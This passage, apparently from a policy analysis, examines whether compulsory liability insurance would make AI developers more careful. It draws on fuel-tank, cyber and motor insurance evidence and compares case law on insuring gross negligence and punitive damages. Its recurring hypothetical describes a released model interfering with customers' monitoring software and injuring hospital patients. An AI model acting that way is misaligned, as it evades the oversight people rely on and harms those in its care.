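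His evidence is suggestive at best. He cites reports of developers rushing safety tests, OpenAI's disbanding of the team working on how to control future, more powerful systems, and a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. None of this measures how far developers fall short of the care they should take, but it does suggest that *D* is larger for catastrophes than for everyday failures, which customers notice and punish. A mandate covering everyday failures could add moral hazard where the market already works reasonably well.

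Trout also asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He doubts it, and takes this as a sign that judgment-proofness isn't the only problem. But this also counts against insurance, because if setting aside $20 billion would not change a chief executive's behaviour, a much smaller premium probably wouldn't either. The insurer would have to rely on inspecting models and refusing cover.

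Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017) raise a similar doubt with a model of companies that can fail either by losing money or by causing an accident. When losing money is the greater danger, companies take even less care than the usual judgment-proof calculation predicts. Trout thinks this describes AI start-ups that must keep growing to satisfy their investors. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help such companies and would prefer to require a minimum level of assets. Trout answers that this requirement would bring more of them close to failure. But premiums are also a burden, so his better reply is that insurers can do more than charge money.

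### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-documented example of insurers making companies more careful involves leaking fuel tanks. Federal regulations issued in 1988 required owners of underground tanks to show that they could pay at least $1 million for each leak. They could buy private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner the same small fee per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or old steel. Such funds typically charged $100 per tank per year. Michigan's fund became insolvent, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

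*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states before and after the change.

| Average leaks per year, per 100 facilities | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 |

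Leaks fell everywhere, but Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's. That is almost a quarter of Michigan's original rate, or roughly 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, this saved about $400 million. Stations did not close at a higher rate in Michigan than in Illinois, so closures alone cannot explain the difference.

The private insurers' prices suggest how it happened. One major insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums (in present value) and cost at most about $3,000 extra, so the discount exceeded the cost of the precaution, as it does in the last column of the hospital table.

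Insurance may not explain all of Michigan's improvement. The state started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve, although its leaks also fell by a larger percentage. Federal rules required every state's old tanks to meet new standards by the end of 1998, so insurers may partly have brought forward upgrades that were coming anyway. Differences in reporting could also distort the results, but Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because hiding a leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors would probably find the leak when the owner replaced the tank.

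The comparison is also between two kinds of insurance, so it shows that risk-based premiums worked better than flat ones, not that insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones. The effect of an AI mandate would therefore depend on how insurers set premiums. Insurers can price a tank's risk using its age and material, which are easy to report and good predictors of leaks. Nobody has yet found an equally reliable predictor of whether a frontier model will cause an accident.

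The state funds could also deny payment to owners who broke the technical rules. A federal official told Yin and colleagues he had heard that states did not always do so, because withholding the money would delay the clean-up. A government that relied on a gross negligence exclusion to discipline AI developers would be similarly tempted not to enforce it, because withholding payment would delay compensation for injured people.

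### Evidence from drivers

Evidence from car insurance supports the critics. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths in American states during a period when many states made car insurance compulsory or limited drivers' liability, and concluded in a 2004 article that wider insurance coverage led to more deaths. Trout cites the article as strong evidence of moral hazard. The effect is hard to isolate because states differ in many ways besides their insurance laws, but unlike the fuel tank study, this is a study of compulsory liability insurance itself.

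Drivers also risk dying in a crash, which gives them a strong reason to be careful that AI developers lack. If insurance can make people more careless even when their own lives are at risk, it could do so more easily when only strangers are in danger.

On the other hand, insurers have traditionally known little about how each customer drives, and customers can become more careful when insurers monitor them. Trout cites research on American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. They were safer than average to begin with and became 30% safer still. These drivers volunteered, so the result might not apply to developers that were forced to accept monitoring. Still, it fits the evidence from fuel tanks, where insurance also worked better when the insurer could see what customers were doing and set premiums accordingly.

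### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data breaches, is probably the closest precedent for AI. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The government hoped insurers would learn which defences worked and reward companies for adopting them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but the rest of the plan failed.

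Cyber insurers had trouble finding out how secure their customers were. They relied on long questionnaires, which could establish that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Most ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware claims surprised them, and they raised prices sharply. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because accident data is scarce and soon out of date, and most insurers lack the expertise to judge a model's safety. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer direct regulation, starting with compulsory audits and reporting of harm.

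Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replied that cyber insurers have since improved. He says they now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain defences, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, but gives no data. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a less favourable account, in which the market took about 20 years to mature and insurers still never built the means to verify customers' security.

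Neither Schwarcz and Wolff's essay nor Trout's reply compares breaches at insured companies with breaches at similar uninsured ones, so the net effect of cyber insurance remains uncertain. The sceptics have the stronger argument about pricing, though. Trout himself accepts that premiums based on size and industry give up a key tool for rewarding good behaviour. He argues that such premiums still rise as a developer grows and deploys more, which could slow the race. That may be true, but a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one of the same size. For a rich developer, insurance priced this way weakens the case for testing, as the middle column of the table shows.

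In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham predict that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They may well be right, but that growth would not settle whether insurance makes developers more careful, because an insurer can profit by charging enough overall without knowing which of its customers are careful.

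AI insurers might do better because they could test a model directly. Trout points out that attacking a live AI system to look for weaknesses is cheap, whereas nobody can stage a meltdown to test a nuclear plant. But insurers would need access, and CSIS notes that they currently cannot see which models their customers run, for what purpose, or whether the claimed safeguards exist. A mandate could require developers to give insurers access to their models and test results. Without that access, insurers would probably rely on questionnaires.

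Both sides also describe insurers making matters worse. After cyberattacks, some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim companies, so that nobody could use the findings to prove negligence. This protected the companies from lawsuits, but they learned less about preventing the next attack. An AI insurer could similarly lower its expected claims by advising developers to write down fewer warnings. Trout and his critics agree that the law should require developers to disclose more, whatever it does about insurance.

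### Factories and nuclear plants

Trout favours precedents from industries where liability was clear and the insurer stood to lose a lot. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers sent in inspectors and engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. That period also included a depression, a world war and the introduction of much new machinery, and Trout offers no comparison group, so we don't know how much of the fall was due to insurers.

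Nuclear power is a better guide to catastrophes. By the 1970s, according to Trout, insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government report of the time estimated once in 20,000. The insurers were closer to the actual rate, despite having very little data. Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Insurers inspected the plants throughout, but so did a federal regulator with the power to revoke licences, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

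Liability insurance did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. American nuclear operators already held it, from a pool of commercial insurers that appears to have monitored them seriously. Trout concedes that the sceptics have a point. The operators formed the mutual he admires, and a body to inspect one another's plants, only after the accident.

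## Does the law allow insurance against one's own gross negligence?

In most places, a company can generally buy liability insurance that pays the compensation it owes victims of its own gross negligence, and often of its recklessness too. Courts and legislatures disagree much more about punitive damages, which several American states don't let an insurer pay. A policy may cover less than the law allows.

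These points are easy to confuse because a single finding of gross negligence can lead to both compensatory and punitive damages. Suppose the court in the hospital case awards the patients $260 million in compensation and another $100 million to punish the developer. The law may allow an insurer to pay towards the $260 million but not the $100 million. Even if the law allows both, the insurer owes only what it promised in the policy.

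### New York

In *Home Insurance v. American Home Products Corp* (1990), the New York Court of Appeals held that the state's public policy forbids insurance for punitive damages, even if the conduct was grossly negligent or reckless rather than intentional, and even if another state's court made the award. A two-year-old boy had suffered severe, permanent injuries from a drug whose manufacturer knew of certain risks and had not warned doctors about them. An Illinois jury awarded $9.2 million in compensation and $13 million in punitive damages. One of the manufacturer's insurers refused to pay towards the punitive damages, and the Court of Appeals agreed with the insurer.

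The judges reasoned that insuring punitive damages would defeat their purpose, which is to punish and deter. The victim does not need that insurance, because the compensatory award has already covered the loss. The judges also repeated a rule from an earlier case, about a dentist, that an insurer may still pay compensation when the insured was grossly negligent or reckless. A developer that ignores a failed safety test is much like a drug maker that knows of a danger and keeps quiet. Under New York law, the developer's insurer could pay its share of the $260 million in compensation but none of the $100 million in punitive damages.

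The New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp* (1985) helps explain why the law treats compensation differently. A construction company had promised to cover a power company's liability for injuries arising from the construction work. After a jury found the power company grossly negligent, the construction company argued that it no longer had to keep the promise. The court enforced the promise, holding that public policy forbids such an indemnity only for intentional injury.

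This does not conflict with the New York burglary cases, in which proof of gross negligence would defeat a clause protecting the alarm company. That clause stopped the art gallery from recovering its loss, whereas an indemnity leaves the victim's claim intact and only changes who pays it. *Austro* concerned a contract between two businesses, not an insurance policy, but the court took its rule from the dentist's insurance case.

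Courts still apply the distinction. The New York Appellate Division's *Marolf v Rapid Response Monitoring Services Incorporated* (2018) arose from the death of a woman who had used her apartment's emergency alarm and received no help. The company that installed the alarm had agreed by contract to cover the liability of the company that monitored it. The court enforced the contract and said it would do so even if the monitoring company had been grossly negligent.

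### California

Under section 533 of the *California Insurance Code*, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the policyholder's "wilful act", but it remains liable for losses caused by negligence. The current version dates from 1935, and California has had a statute on the subject since at least 1896. Courts read section 533 into every insurance policy. In *Century-National Ins. v. Garcia*, the California Supreme Court noted that it applies even though the state's standard fire policy has no exclusion for intentional acts.

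A company's carelessness almost always involves some deliberate act, such as releasing a model, so the meaning of "wilful" matters. In *J. C. Penney Casualty Ins. Co. v. M. K.* (1991), the majority of the California Supreme Court wrote that section 533 "does not preclude coverage for acts that are negligent or reckless". They cited an earlier opinion in which the court had said that even conscious disregard for other people's safety, as in drunk driving, was not wilful in this sense.

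The case concerned a man who had repeatedly molested a neighbour's five-year-old daughter. The girl and her mother dropped their claims of intentional wrongdoing before trial and won $500,000 for negligence alone. His insurer had reserved its rights, so the finding of negligence did not bind it. The court held that the insurer owed nothing, because an intent to molest a child is an intent to harm her. People harmed by AI likewise could not collect insurance money for deliberate harm by calling it negligence.

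Cases are difficult when a company expected harm but did not want it. In *Shell Oil v. Winterthur* (1993), a dispute about pollution, a California appeal court held that a wilful act includes a deliberate act that the policyholder expected to cause harm. In the hospital case, the executive who understood the test report expected the model to interfere with customers' monitoring software. That isn't quite the same as expecting it to injure patients, but an insurer could argue that injuries were an obvious result of the interference. Courts don't always accept such arguments. *California Insurance Code Section 533 Does Not Necessarily Bar Coverage*, a note by the law firm Wiley, describes a 2023 ruling that a claim of retaliation against police officers was not automatically excluded from their employer's insurance.

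California does not allow insurance for punitive damages, as its Supreme Court confirmed in *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999). Section 533.5 of the code also bars cover for fines, penalties and restitution in criminal cases, and in certain unfair competition and false advertising cases brought by government lawyers. If the patients and the state attorney general both sued the developer, its insurer might be able to pay the patients' compensation but not the state's penalties.

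### Texas and Delaware

In *Fairfield Insurance Co. v. Stephens Martin Paving, LP* (2008), the Texas Supreme Court held that public policy did not stop an employer's insurer from paying exemplary damages, the Texas term for punitive damages, for gross negligence. A machine had rolled over and killed Roy Bennett, an employee of a highway paving company. His family received workers' compensation, which barred them from suing for ordinary damages, but they could still seek exemplary damages if they proved gross negligence. The court relied on the fact that the state insurance department, using powers the legislature had given it, had approved the standard policy.

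The judges limited this holding to workers' compensation and deliberately left other kinds of insurance open. A developer in Texas could therefore cite the case to support insuring punitive damages but could not rely on it. On compensatory damages, a concurring opinion noted that one Texas appeal court had upheld an agreement to indemnify someone for his own gross negligence, and that the state's Supreme Court had not ruled on whether such agreements are valid.

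The Texas Supreme Court also counted the other states' positions in 2008. Of the 45 states whose highest court or legislature had addressed the insurance of punitive damages, 25 generally allowed it and 8 broadly prohibited it. Another 7 allowed it only for vicarious liability, which means liability for someone else's conduct. The remaining 5 had addressed only the insurance that drivers buy in case an uninsured motorist hits them. Some of these states may have changed their positions since then.

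The exception for vicarious liability could matter for AI, because a company acts only through its employees. The Texas judges suggested that a company should perhaps be able to insure against punitive damages if its managers neither took part in an employee's wrongdoing nor knew about it, because otherwise many people would suffer for one person's misconduct. That argument would help a developer whose engineer hid the three bad runs, but not one whose executive read the report and released the model. New York's highest court left the issue open in *Hartford Accident & Indemnity Co. v. Village of Hempstead*, a case about police violence.

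Delaware is among the most permissive states. Its Supreme Court held in *Whalen v. On-Deck* (1986) that public policy does not prohibit insurance for punitive damages. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), it allowed insurance for company directors and officers to cover even fraud.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have Delaware corporations, but Delaware law might not govern their liability policies. The *Murdock* court gave weight to the place of incorporation because the policy in that case protected directors and officers, whose duties come from the law of that place. In an earlier dispute over a chemical company's general liability insurance, the same court applied New York law because the insurance had closer links to New York. California's stricter rules might similarly apply to a developer based in San Francisco.

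### Germany, Switzerland, France and England

German law treats gross negligence more strictly in property insurance than in liability insurance. Under section 81 of the Insurance Contract Act, if a policyholder causes a loss through gross negligence, the insurer can reduce its payment in proportion to the fault. Under section 103, a liability insurer is excused from paying only if the policyholder harmed the third party intentionally and unlawfully. A company that burns down its own data centre through gross negligence may therefore receive only part of its claim, but it would normally have full liability cover if the same fire injured a neighbour.

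In German law, "intentionally" also covers conditional intent, in which a person foresees that harm may result and accepts it. If the executive in the hospital case thought "patients may get hurt, and so be it", the insurer would owe nothing. If the executive foresaw the danger but trusted that nothing would happen, that would be negligence, however gross, and the insurer would have to pay. Both sections are default rules, so a policy can have a wider exclusion if it complies with German law's controls on unfair standard terms.

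Switzerland does not make the same exception for liability insurance. Article 14 of its Insurance Contract Act lets insurers reduce their payments for gross negligence under both property and liability policies. If a Swiss insurer reduced the $200 million it owed in the hospital case by 30%, it would pay $140 million, and the patients would get $200 million in total, including the developer's $60 million, instead of $260 million. However, when the insurance is compulsory, Swiss law does not let insurers use gross negligence to reduce what they pay victims.

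In France, article L113-1 of the Insurance Code requires the insurer to pay for losses caused by the policyholder's fault, unless the policy contains an exclusion that is explicit and limited in scope. The insurer never pays for intentional fault or for *faute dolosive*. France's highest civil court has defined *faute dolosive* as a deliberate act by someone who knows that harm will inevitably follow. Gross negligence falls well short of that, and so does most recklessness, since a reckless person usually thinks harm is possible or likely, not inevitable. An insurer could try to exclude gross negligence in the policy, but a vague exclusion might not count as limited.

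The English rule comes from cases about public policy. In *Tinline v White Cross Insurance* (1921), the insurer had to cover a driver who had killed a pedestrian and pleaded guilty to manslaughter. He had been grossly negligent but had not meant to hit anyone, so the insurance was valid. In *Gray v Barr* (1971), the Court of Appeal refused cover to a man who had threatened another with a loaded shotgun, which went off and killed him. The court objected to the deliberate threat of violence, even though the man may not have meant to fire. The Court of Appeal has also allowed insurance for exemplary damages, at least where the policyholder is paying for someone else's conduct.

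The table summarises what the law allows if the policy itself contains no relevant exclusion.

| | Compensation after gross negligence | Compensation after recklessness | Punitive damages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Yes | Yes | No |
| California | Yes | Yes, unless the policyholder expected the harm | No |
| Texas | Probably | Probably | Yes in workers' compensation, otherwise unsettled |
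| Delaware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes, unless the policyholder accepted the harm | Courts don't award them |
| Switzerland | Yes, but the insurer may reduce its payment | Reduced, or nothing if the policyholder accepted the harm | Courts don't award them |
| France | Yes | Usually | Courts don't generally award them |
| England | Yes | Usually, but not in marine insurance | Yes for vicarious liability, otherwise less certain |

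### The fisherman who kept his liability cap and lost his insurance

In 2006 Réal Vallée was fishing for crab in the St Lawrence River in Quebec when his anchor snagged a fibre-optic cable. He pulled it up and cut it with an electric saw. A few days later he caught the same cable and cut it again. He thought it was out of use because he had once glanced at a map in a local museum on which someone had written "abandonné" across a line in the river. The cable was in use, and the court set the damages at $980,433.54, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada Expands Scope of Wilful Misconduct Marine Exclusion*.

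The limit on his liability and his insurance cover both depended on how badly he had behaved. An international convention capped his liability at $500,000, much as the Solong's owners hoped to cap theirs. He would lose the cap if he had meant to cause the loss, or if he had been reckless and acted "with knowledge that such loss would probably result", as quoted in Mondaq's *Limitation of liability, wilful misconduct and loss of insurance coverage*. Under Canada's Marine Insurance Act, his insurer did not have to pay for losses attributable to his "wilful misconduct". The lower courts had held that he lost both the cap and the insurance.

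In *Peracomo Inc. v. Telus Communications* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada restored the cap on the fisherman's liability but not his insurance cover. The cap's wording made his knowledge of the loss decisive. He cut the cable deliberately but thought it was worthless, so he neither intended to cause a costly repair nor knew that one would probably follow. Justice Cromwell, writing for the majority, also stressed that the convention's drafters had meant the cap to be very hard to break.

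The insurance test did not require Vallée to know that a loss was likely. Mondaq's *This Week at the SCC* (2014) quotes Cromwell's description of it as "simply misconduct with reckless indifference to the known risk despite a duty to know". A fisherman has a duty to know about the cables where he fishes. The CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases, records that Vallée's charts were out of date. He made no proper check before using the saw. Justice Wagner dissented on this point because he thought the two tests should match, and he would have made the insurer pay.

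The Supreme Court of Canada limited the liability of Vallée and the company that owned his boat to $500,000, about half the cable owners' loss. The insurer owed nothing, so the owners could claim only from the fisherman and his company.

The same thing could happen with AI if a legislature capped developers' liability and also required them to insure it. The executive who glanced at a test report and assumed that an engineer had fixed the problem might keep the cap, because he did not know that harm was likely, but lose the insurance, because he should have checked. The victims would then have a smaller claim and no reliable source of payment. A legislature could avoid this by using the same test for both, as in the 2021 International Maritime Organization resolution discussed in the Solong case. Under that resolution, a shipowner should lose the cap only for conduct bad enough that it would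 lose its insurance too.

### What the policy itself promises

The usual American general liability policy excludes injury that the policyholder "expected or intended" but does not mention gross negligence. An insurer that sells this policy has therefore normally agreed to cover injury caused by gross negligence, whether or not anyone thought about it at the time.

It is harder to tell whether a policy covers punitive damages. Some policies exclude them by name, while others promise to pay "all sums" the policyholder legally owes as damages, and the parties can dispute whether that includes punitive damages. In *Fairfield*, the Texas court assumed that the policy's wording covered exemplary damages, because the Fifth Circuit had asked it only about public policy. When the case returned, the Fifth Circuit noted that the Texas court had not decided what the wording covered. Some insurers favour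 the policyholder by agreeing to apply the law of whichever relevant state allows punitive damages to be insured.

Courts tend to read exclusions narrowly. In *Burnett v International Insurance Company of Hanover* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered a policy that excluded liability arising from "deliberate acts". A doorman had killed a customer while restraining him with a neck hold. The hold was deliberate, but the court ruled that the exclusion did not extend to recklessness, so the insurer had to pay the man's widow. An AI insurer that doesn't want to cover reckless releases would therefore have to exclude them clearly.

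### Does insuring bad conduct encourage it?

The American debate goes back to two cases about drunk drivers, both of which the Texas judges discussed in *Fairfield*. In *Northwestern National Casualty v. McNulty* (1962), Judge John Minor Wisdom refused to let an insurer pay punitive damages, arguing that a person who can insure against punishment "gains a freedom of misconduct". Two years later, in *Lazenby v. Universal Underwriters*, Tennessee's highest court disagreed. The judges thought that if the threat of criminal punishment did not stop people from driving drunk, the loss of insurance for punitive damages probably wouldn't either.

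The Tennessee argument is less convincing for an AI developer. A drunk driver isn't thinking about insurance, but a company deciding whether to delay a release may well consider what an accident would cost it. In his concurring opinion in *Fairfield*, Justice Nathan Hecht rejected the suggestion that higher premiums and a damaged reputation would be punishment enough. He thought insurance could leave the wrongdoer paying only "a sliver of the sanction", with other policyholders paying the rest.

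But Wisdom did not extend his argument to compensatory damages. He wrote that they exist mainly so that an innocent person does not bear the loss, and that insuring them does not frustrate that purpose. His view is better for large AI accidents. In the hospital case, the award uses up all the developer's money with or without insurance, so refusing cover would take $200 million from the patients without costing the developer any more.

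The concern that insurance encourages bad conduct is more serious when the developer can afford the award, because insurance would then spare it most of the cost. But the insurer could pay the patients and then recover some of the money from the developer, which would preserve the deterrent.

The victims' need for money is a much weaker reason to insure punitive damages, and in a large accident such insurance could even hurt them. Suppose the first patient to reach trial wins $10 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages. If the policy covers both, the developer pays the first $10 million and the insurer pays the other $100 million, which leaves only $100 million of the $200 million limit for everyone else. A legislature that makes insurance compulsory to compensate victims therefore has good reason to exclude punitive damages from the minimum cover, even in a state that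 allows companies to insure them.

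## How do compulsory schemes for lawyers, doctors, employers and drivers treat reckless conduct?

Compulsory insurance laws rarely let an insurer refuse to pay a victim because the policyholder was grossly negligent or reckless. The schemes for lawyers, doctors, employers and drivers mostly let insurers refuse payment only for dishonesty, deliberate harm or a knowing breach of duty. Even then, a fund sometimes pays the victim. In several schemes, the insurer must pay the victim first and can then recover the money from the policyholder.

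An insurer can write a gross negligence clause as an exclusion or as a condition. A condition makes cover depend on something the policyholder does, such as running safety tests. Some compulsory insurance laws restrict conditions but leave insurers fairly free to write exclusions, and victims have gone without compensation as a result.

### Solicitors in England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) requires every law firm it authorises to buy professional indemnity insurance, which covers liability for mistakes in professional work. A firm that cannot get this insurance must close. The minimum limit per claim is £3 million for most companies and limited liability partnerships and £2 million for other firms, and the insurer pays legal costs in addition to that limit.

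The policy has to follow the SRA's minimum terms, which contain a closed list of permitted exclusions. The list includes fines, trading debts, and punitive damages under American or Canadian law (except for defamation), but not gross negligence or recklessness. The insurer also can't refuse to pay because the firm broke a condition of the policy, or even because it lied to get the policy.

The list includes dishonesty, but only for a person who committed or condoned it. If one partner steals a client's money, the insurer can refuse to cover that partner but must still cover the others. A company loses its cover only if all its directors committed or condoned the dishonesty. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would still be insured if four of its five directors agreed to hide a failed safety test.

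Recklessness can occasionally count as dishonesty. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), English law has treated a false statement as fraudulent if the speaker did not care whether it was true. A solicitor who assures a buyer that nobody else has a claim to a house, without checking or caring, could therefore lose cover personally, while one who does the check very badly would keep it.

The insurer can seek repayment from people who knowingly or recklessly misled it, broke the policy's terms, or committed or condoned dishonesty. It can recover only what is fair given the harm to its own interests. Gross negligence in the legal work does not in itself entitle the insurer to repayment, so the insurer usually bears that cost permanently.

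Clients normally claim against the firm, not the insurer. If the firm becomes insolvent, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets them claim from the insurer. The SRA can also direct an insurer to pay a claim while the insurer still disputes whether the policy applies. If a firm had no insurance, its clients may be able to claim from the profession's compensation fund, as the Legal Services Board's *Final Decision Notice* (2019) explains.

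An article in Manchester Law Society's *SRA Proposal to amend the minimum terms* attributes part of the high price of solicitors' insurance to its unusually wide cover, but does not say how much. A ban on exclusions is also of little use to a client whose insurer has collapsed, and the article criticises the SRA for continuing to accept insurers without a financial strength rating after five such insurers had failed.

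### Lawyers in Germany

Section 51 of the Federal Lawyers' Act requires every lawyer admitted in Germany to have insurance. According to a leaflet from Saxony's bar (Rechtsanwaltskammer Sachsen, *Merkblatt zur Berufshaftpflichtversicherung*, 2026), the minimum is €250,000 per claim, and the insurer may cap its payments at four times that amount per year. Law firms whose members are not personally liable generally need €2.5 million per claim, or €1 million if they have no more than ten professionals.

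Section 51 lets the insurer exclude claims for a "knowing breach of duty", which means that the lawyer knew of the duty and knew they were breaking it. Missing a court deadline because the file lay unread for months is not a knowing breach, however gross the negligence. But a lawyer commits one if they pay out a client's money early as a favour, knowing that it must stay in an account until a sale is complete, even if they are sure that nothing will go wrong.

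This exclusion is therefore wider than the ordinary German exclusion for intent, which requires the policyholder to have at least accepted that harm might follow. Suppose an AI developer's own rules, or a regulator's, forbade releasing a model that had failed a test. An executive who knowingly broke that rule but expected no harm could lose cover under a clause like the one for lawyers, while under the ordinary exclusion the insurer would still have to pay.

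The client bears the loss if the exclusion applies and the lawyer can't pay. German legislators seem to have recognised this problem in 2013, when they created a form of partnership whose partners are not personally liable for professional mistakes. They did not let insurers exclude knowing breaches by these partnerships. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer, since its shareholders are not personally liable either.

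Clients generally can't claim directly from the insurer. The German tax advisers' chamber (BStBK) explains this for its own profession's similar insurance in *Hinweise zur Berufshaftpflichtversicherung*. The law makes exceptions if the professional is insolvent or has disappeared. The insurer must also tell the bar when a lawyer's policy ends, so that the bar can act if the lawyer has no cover, according to the reinsurer Deutsche Rück's *Berufshaftpflicht für Kammerberufe* (2022).

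### Doctors in Wisconsin and the United Kingdom

Wisconsin requires most doctors and hospitals to have at least $1 million of cover per incident and $3 million per year. They can buy insurance or qualify as self-insurers. A licensing board can suspend or refuse to renew the licence of anyone who doesn't comply.

Wisconsin's statutes also determine what a malpractice policy covers. Every policy is "deemed conclusively" to promise to pay any settlement or judgment under the malpractice law, up to the limit. The law makes no exception for gross negligence, so a clause excluding it would probably have no effect. Patients can sue the insurer directly, because Wisconsin makes liability insurers answerable to anyone their policyholders negligently injure.

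Wisconsin's Injured Patients and Families Compensation Fund, set up in 1975, pays malpractice damages above a doctor's policy limit. Doctors who have the required insurance owe nothing beyond that limit. The fund does not pay for injuries caused by an intentional crime, but the statute has no similar exception for recklessness. State law caps damages for pain and suffering at $750,000, which reduces what the fund has to pay.

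Participating doctors and hospitals pay for the fund, according to the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Injured Patients and Families Compensation Fund (IPFCF)* (2026). Their fees depend partly on their specialty and can rise if they have cost the fund a lot of money. That gives them more reason to be careful than the flat fees that Illinois and Indiana charged owners of fuel tanks. The fund can therefore charge careless doctors more without excluding gross negligence.

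The United Kingdom leaves much more to the doctor and the organisation providing cover. Since 2014, practising doctors have had to hold insurance or an indemnity arrangement appropriate to the risks of their work, but the law sets no minimum amount of cover and does not list permitted exclusions. State schemes cover most National Health Service work, so the duty matters most for private practice, where many doctors belong to mutual organisations that have discretion over whether to pay a claim.

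The case of Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon who carried out unnecessary operations, showed the weakness of that arrangement. A jury convicted him of wounding in 2017. His indemnity organisation used its discretion to refuse cover for his private patients' claims. About 750 of those patients eventually shared a fund of some £37 million, most of it from Spire Healthcare, the company that ran the private hospitals. Without a large company involved, they might have received little. Paterson's conduct was worse than reckless, but his patients could control neither that nor whether he was insured. A public inquiry in 2020 recommended a national safety net for such patients.

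### Employers in Great Britain

The *Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969* requires almost every business with employees in Great Britain to insure against liability for their employees' work injuries and diseases. Many public bodies are exempt, as is, since 2005, any company whose only employee owns at least half of it, as Insurance Law Monthly's *Recent legislation* reports. The minimum cover is £5 million per incident, including legal costs.

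*The Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Regulations 1998* forbid any condition, "in whatever terms", that removes cover because the employer failed to take reasonable care of its employees, broke safety laws or failed to keep specified records. A gross negligence condition would also be forbidden, because a grossly negligent employer has failed to take reasonable care.

The insurer may still require the employer to repay the compensation. Suppose a factory owner removes the guard from a machine to speed up production, and an employee loses a hand. The insurer must compensate the employee in full, but if the policy contains a repayment clause, it can then recover the money from the owner. The employee doesn't have to prove that the owner's conduct was any worse than the claim itself requires.

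These rules did not help an apprentice joiner named Campbell, who was injured by an electric saw in 2006. His employer's policy excluded injuries from powered woodworking machinery. The 1998 Regulations did not forbid this because the exclusion concerned a kind of work rather than the employer's carelessness. The company went into liquidation, and Campbell sued its director for failing to arrange proper insurance. The UK Supreme Court rejected his claim by three to two in *Campbell v Peter Gordon Joiners Ltd* (2016).

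The employer had committed a criminal offence by buying inadequate insurance, but that did not give Campbell any money. Britain has no general fund for employees of uninsured companies, though insurers pay for a scheme for some victims of mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, who cannot trace an employer or insurer. An AI insurance law that banned gross negligence exclusions could leave a similar gap if it let insurers exclude, say, all harm from models that operate other software.

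Wisconsin has a comparable rule for employers' liability policies. If the employer breaks a policy condition about safety rules, the insurer must still pay the injured person and can then recover the money from the employer. But in *Bortz v. Merrimac Mutual Insurance Co.* (1979), a state appeal court held that "condition" in this rule does not include an exclusion, so an insurer might avoid the rule by redrafting its safety condition as an exclusion. The phrase "in whatever terms" in Britain's rule is meant to make such redrafting harder.

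### Drivers: pay the victim first, recover later

Motor insurance has the most developed rules on reckless conduct, probably because drunk and reckless driving is common. The *Road Traffic Act 1988* requires anyone who uses a motor vehicle on a road or other public place in Great Britain to have insurance. Cover must be unlimited for death and injury, and at least £1.2 million per accident for property damage.

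Suppose a driver's policy excludes drunk driving. The driver drinks heavily, hits a pedestrian and owes them £800,000. Section 148 of the Act stops the insurer from relying on restrictions about certain matters, including the driver's physical or mental condition, the state of the vehicle and the number of passengers. The insurer therefore has to pay the £800,000. It can then demand the same sum from the driver, who may have savings of only £20,000, so the insurer rather than the pedestrian bears the risk that the driver can't pay.

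Section 151 requires the insurer to pay a judgment against the driver in some cases where it owes the driver nothing. Insurance Law Monthly's *Motor insurance* explains that this duty can apply even if the policy did not cover that driver. The insurer can then recover the money from the driver, or from a policyholder who allowed the driver to use the car. Since 2003, victims have also been able to sue the insurer directly in most cases, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Enforcing judgments against insurers*.

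The Selby rail crash of 2001 shows how far this protection can extend. Gary Hart fell asleep at the wheel after staying up all night, and his Land Rover ran off a motorway onto a railway line. Two trains collided and ten people died. A jury convicted him of causing death by dangerous driving, but his insurer still had to compensate the victims, at a reported cost of more than £20 million.

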